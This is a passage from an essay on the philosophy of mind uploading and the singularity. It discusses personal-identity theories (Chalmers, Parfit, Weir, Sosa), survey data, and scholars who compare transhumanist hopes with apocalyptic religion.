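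But suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. Dave then seems to be the one with the brain, and the upload seems to be someone else. It is hard to see how destroying the brain would turn the upload into Dave. The two arguments support opposite conclusions about instant uploading that destroys the brain, so at least one must be wrong. Chalmers would hesitate to try this method himself, but he leans toward thinking that Dave would survive it. He is more confident that Dave would survive gradual uploading.

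What happens to you in each case depends on the theory of survival:

| Theory | One upload, no brain left | One upload, brain still alive | Two uploads, no brain left |
|---|---|---|---|
| You are a living organism | You die | You keep your brain | You die |
| You are whoever continues you most closely | You are the upload | You keep your brain | You die, because the uploads tie |
| You are a soul | It depends where the soul goes | It depends where the soul goes | It depends where the soul goes |
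| Identity is not what matters (Parfit) | About as good as survival | You have two successors | About as good as survival |

The last row is the view of the philosopher Derek Parfit. He agrees that you can't be identical to both copies, but denies that this is a disaster. He thinks what matters is that someone in the future is psychologically continuous with you, with your memories and intentions, for example. He argues that if one such successor is as good as ordinary survival, adding another can't make the result as bad as death.

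Chalmers reports that in the 2009 PhilPapers survey, 38% of philosophers thought that someone would survive a teletransporter that destroys the body and rebuilds it from new matter, while 31% thought the person would die. Philosophers are more pessimistic about uploading, which about twice as many respondents considered death as survival in the 2020 results from PhilPeople.

Weir uses Parfit's view to argue that people's reason for wanting to be uploaded conflicts with their reason for thinking it possible. They want it because they hope to enjoy the future in person. But according to Parfit, being there in person matters so much only if identity is a deep fact of the kind a soul would provide. They think uploading would work because they believe a person is just a pattern. If that is true, whether the upload is you depends partly on how much continuity we decide to require, and nothing important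 should depend on such a decision.

The philosopher Ernest Sosa had already answered this kind of argument. Suppose someone loves cubes and learns that a cube is just a solid with six square faces. She should start to value such solids rather than lose interest in cubes. In the same way, if survival turns out to be continuity, we should value continuity. Weir replies that someone who values amethyst because he thinks it magically prevents drunkenness may reasonably stop caring about it when he learns that it is ordinary violet quartz.

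Sosa's example seems closer to the truth. Many people have stopped believing in souls and still want to wake up tomorrow. If they value continuity in everyday life, they can value it in an upload for the same reason, provided that the upload is conscious. If Weir's argument works, it also implies that a naturalist who persists only through continuity has no more reason to care about next week than about an upload. But Weir is right that someone who thinks a person is only a pattern has no basis for expecting a deeper kind of survival, one that guarantees that they themselves will wake up in the computer.

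### The comparison with religion

Scholars of religion have traced these hopes to older ones. Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient Jewish and Christian writers who believed that God would soon defeat evil, raise the dead and give the faithful glorified bodies in a new kingdom. In the modern version, technology soon overcomes the limits of the body, computers recreate the dead, and people live on as software in a virtual world. This outcome is supposed to be inevitable because of the laws of evolution rather than God's plan. Geraci notes that the modern authors almost all reject the God of the Bible.

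Geraci uses Japan to show that people need not have hoped to escape their bodies with the help of machines. In the early days of industrial robotics, Japanese factories often brought in Shinto priests to perform rituals when new robots arrived. Shinto finds the sacred in objects as well as people, and Geraci thinks this helps explain why the Japanese welcomed robots into ordinary life instead.

The theologian Ronald Cole-Turner compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical whose 1970 bestseller interpreted current events as signs of the end times. Both expected the world to change radically within a generation, in stages they could describe in advance. Lindsey reasoned that the last events could come within about forty years of the founding of Israel in 1948. They didn't, and Cole-Turner observes that believers tend to keep their faith and revise the dates. The main difference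 is that Lindsey thought only God could rescue the world, while Kurzweil expects technology to do so.

Tirosh-Samuelson (2012), in *Transhumanism as a Secularist Faith*, traces the resemblance between transhumanism and religion to the biologist Julian Huxley, who published *Religion without Revelation* in 1927 and coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957. She finds that transhumanism shares several things with traditional religions, such as the pursuit of perfection, the wish to end suffering, and the belief that the future will be better than the past. Some of these are too general to show that transhumanism is a faith, since medical researchers also want to end suffering and expect the future to be better.

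The historical comparison may explain why some people find the singularity appealing, but it doesn't show whether the idea is true. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists distrusted his idea partly because it sounded like the creation story in Genesis. Astronomers later found good evidence for what we now call the Big Bang, and Lemaître's religion turned out to be irrelevant to whether he was right. Geraci recognizes this distinction, saying that the promises of Apocalyptic AI influence public debate "whether or not they are plausible".

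The origin of a belief matters when we have no other evidence about whether it is true. If people would believe in digital immortality whatever the evidence, the number of believers is not a reason to expect it. But anyone can examine Good's argument without knowing what its supporters hope for, and measurements of AI progress don't depend on those hopes either.

Proudfoot also cites psychologists who think people hold some beliefs to protect themselves from the fear of death. This idea may help explain the appeal of uploading, but it doesn't explain belief in an intelligence explosion well, because many people who expect one fear it will kill them.
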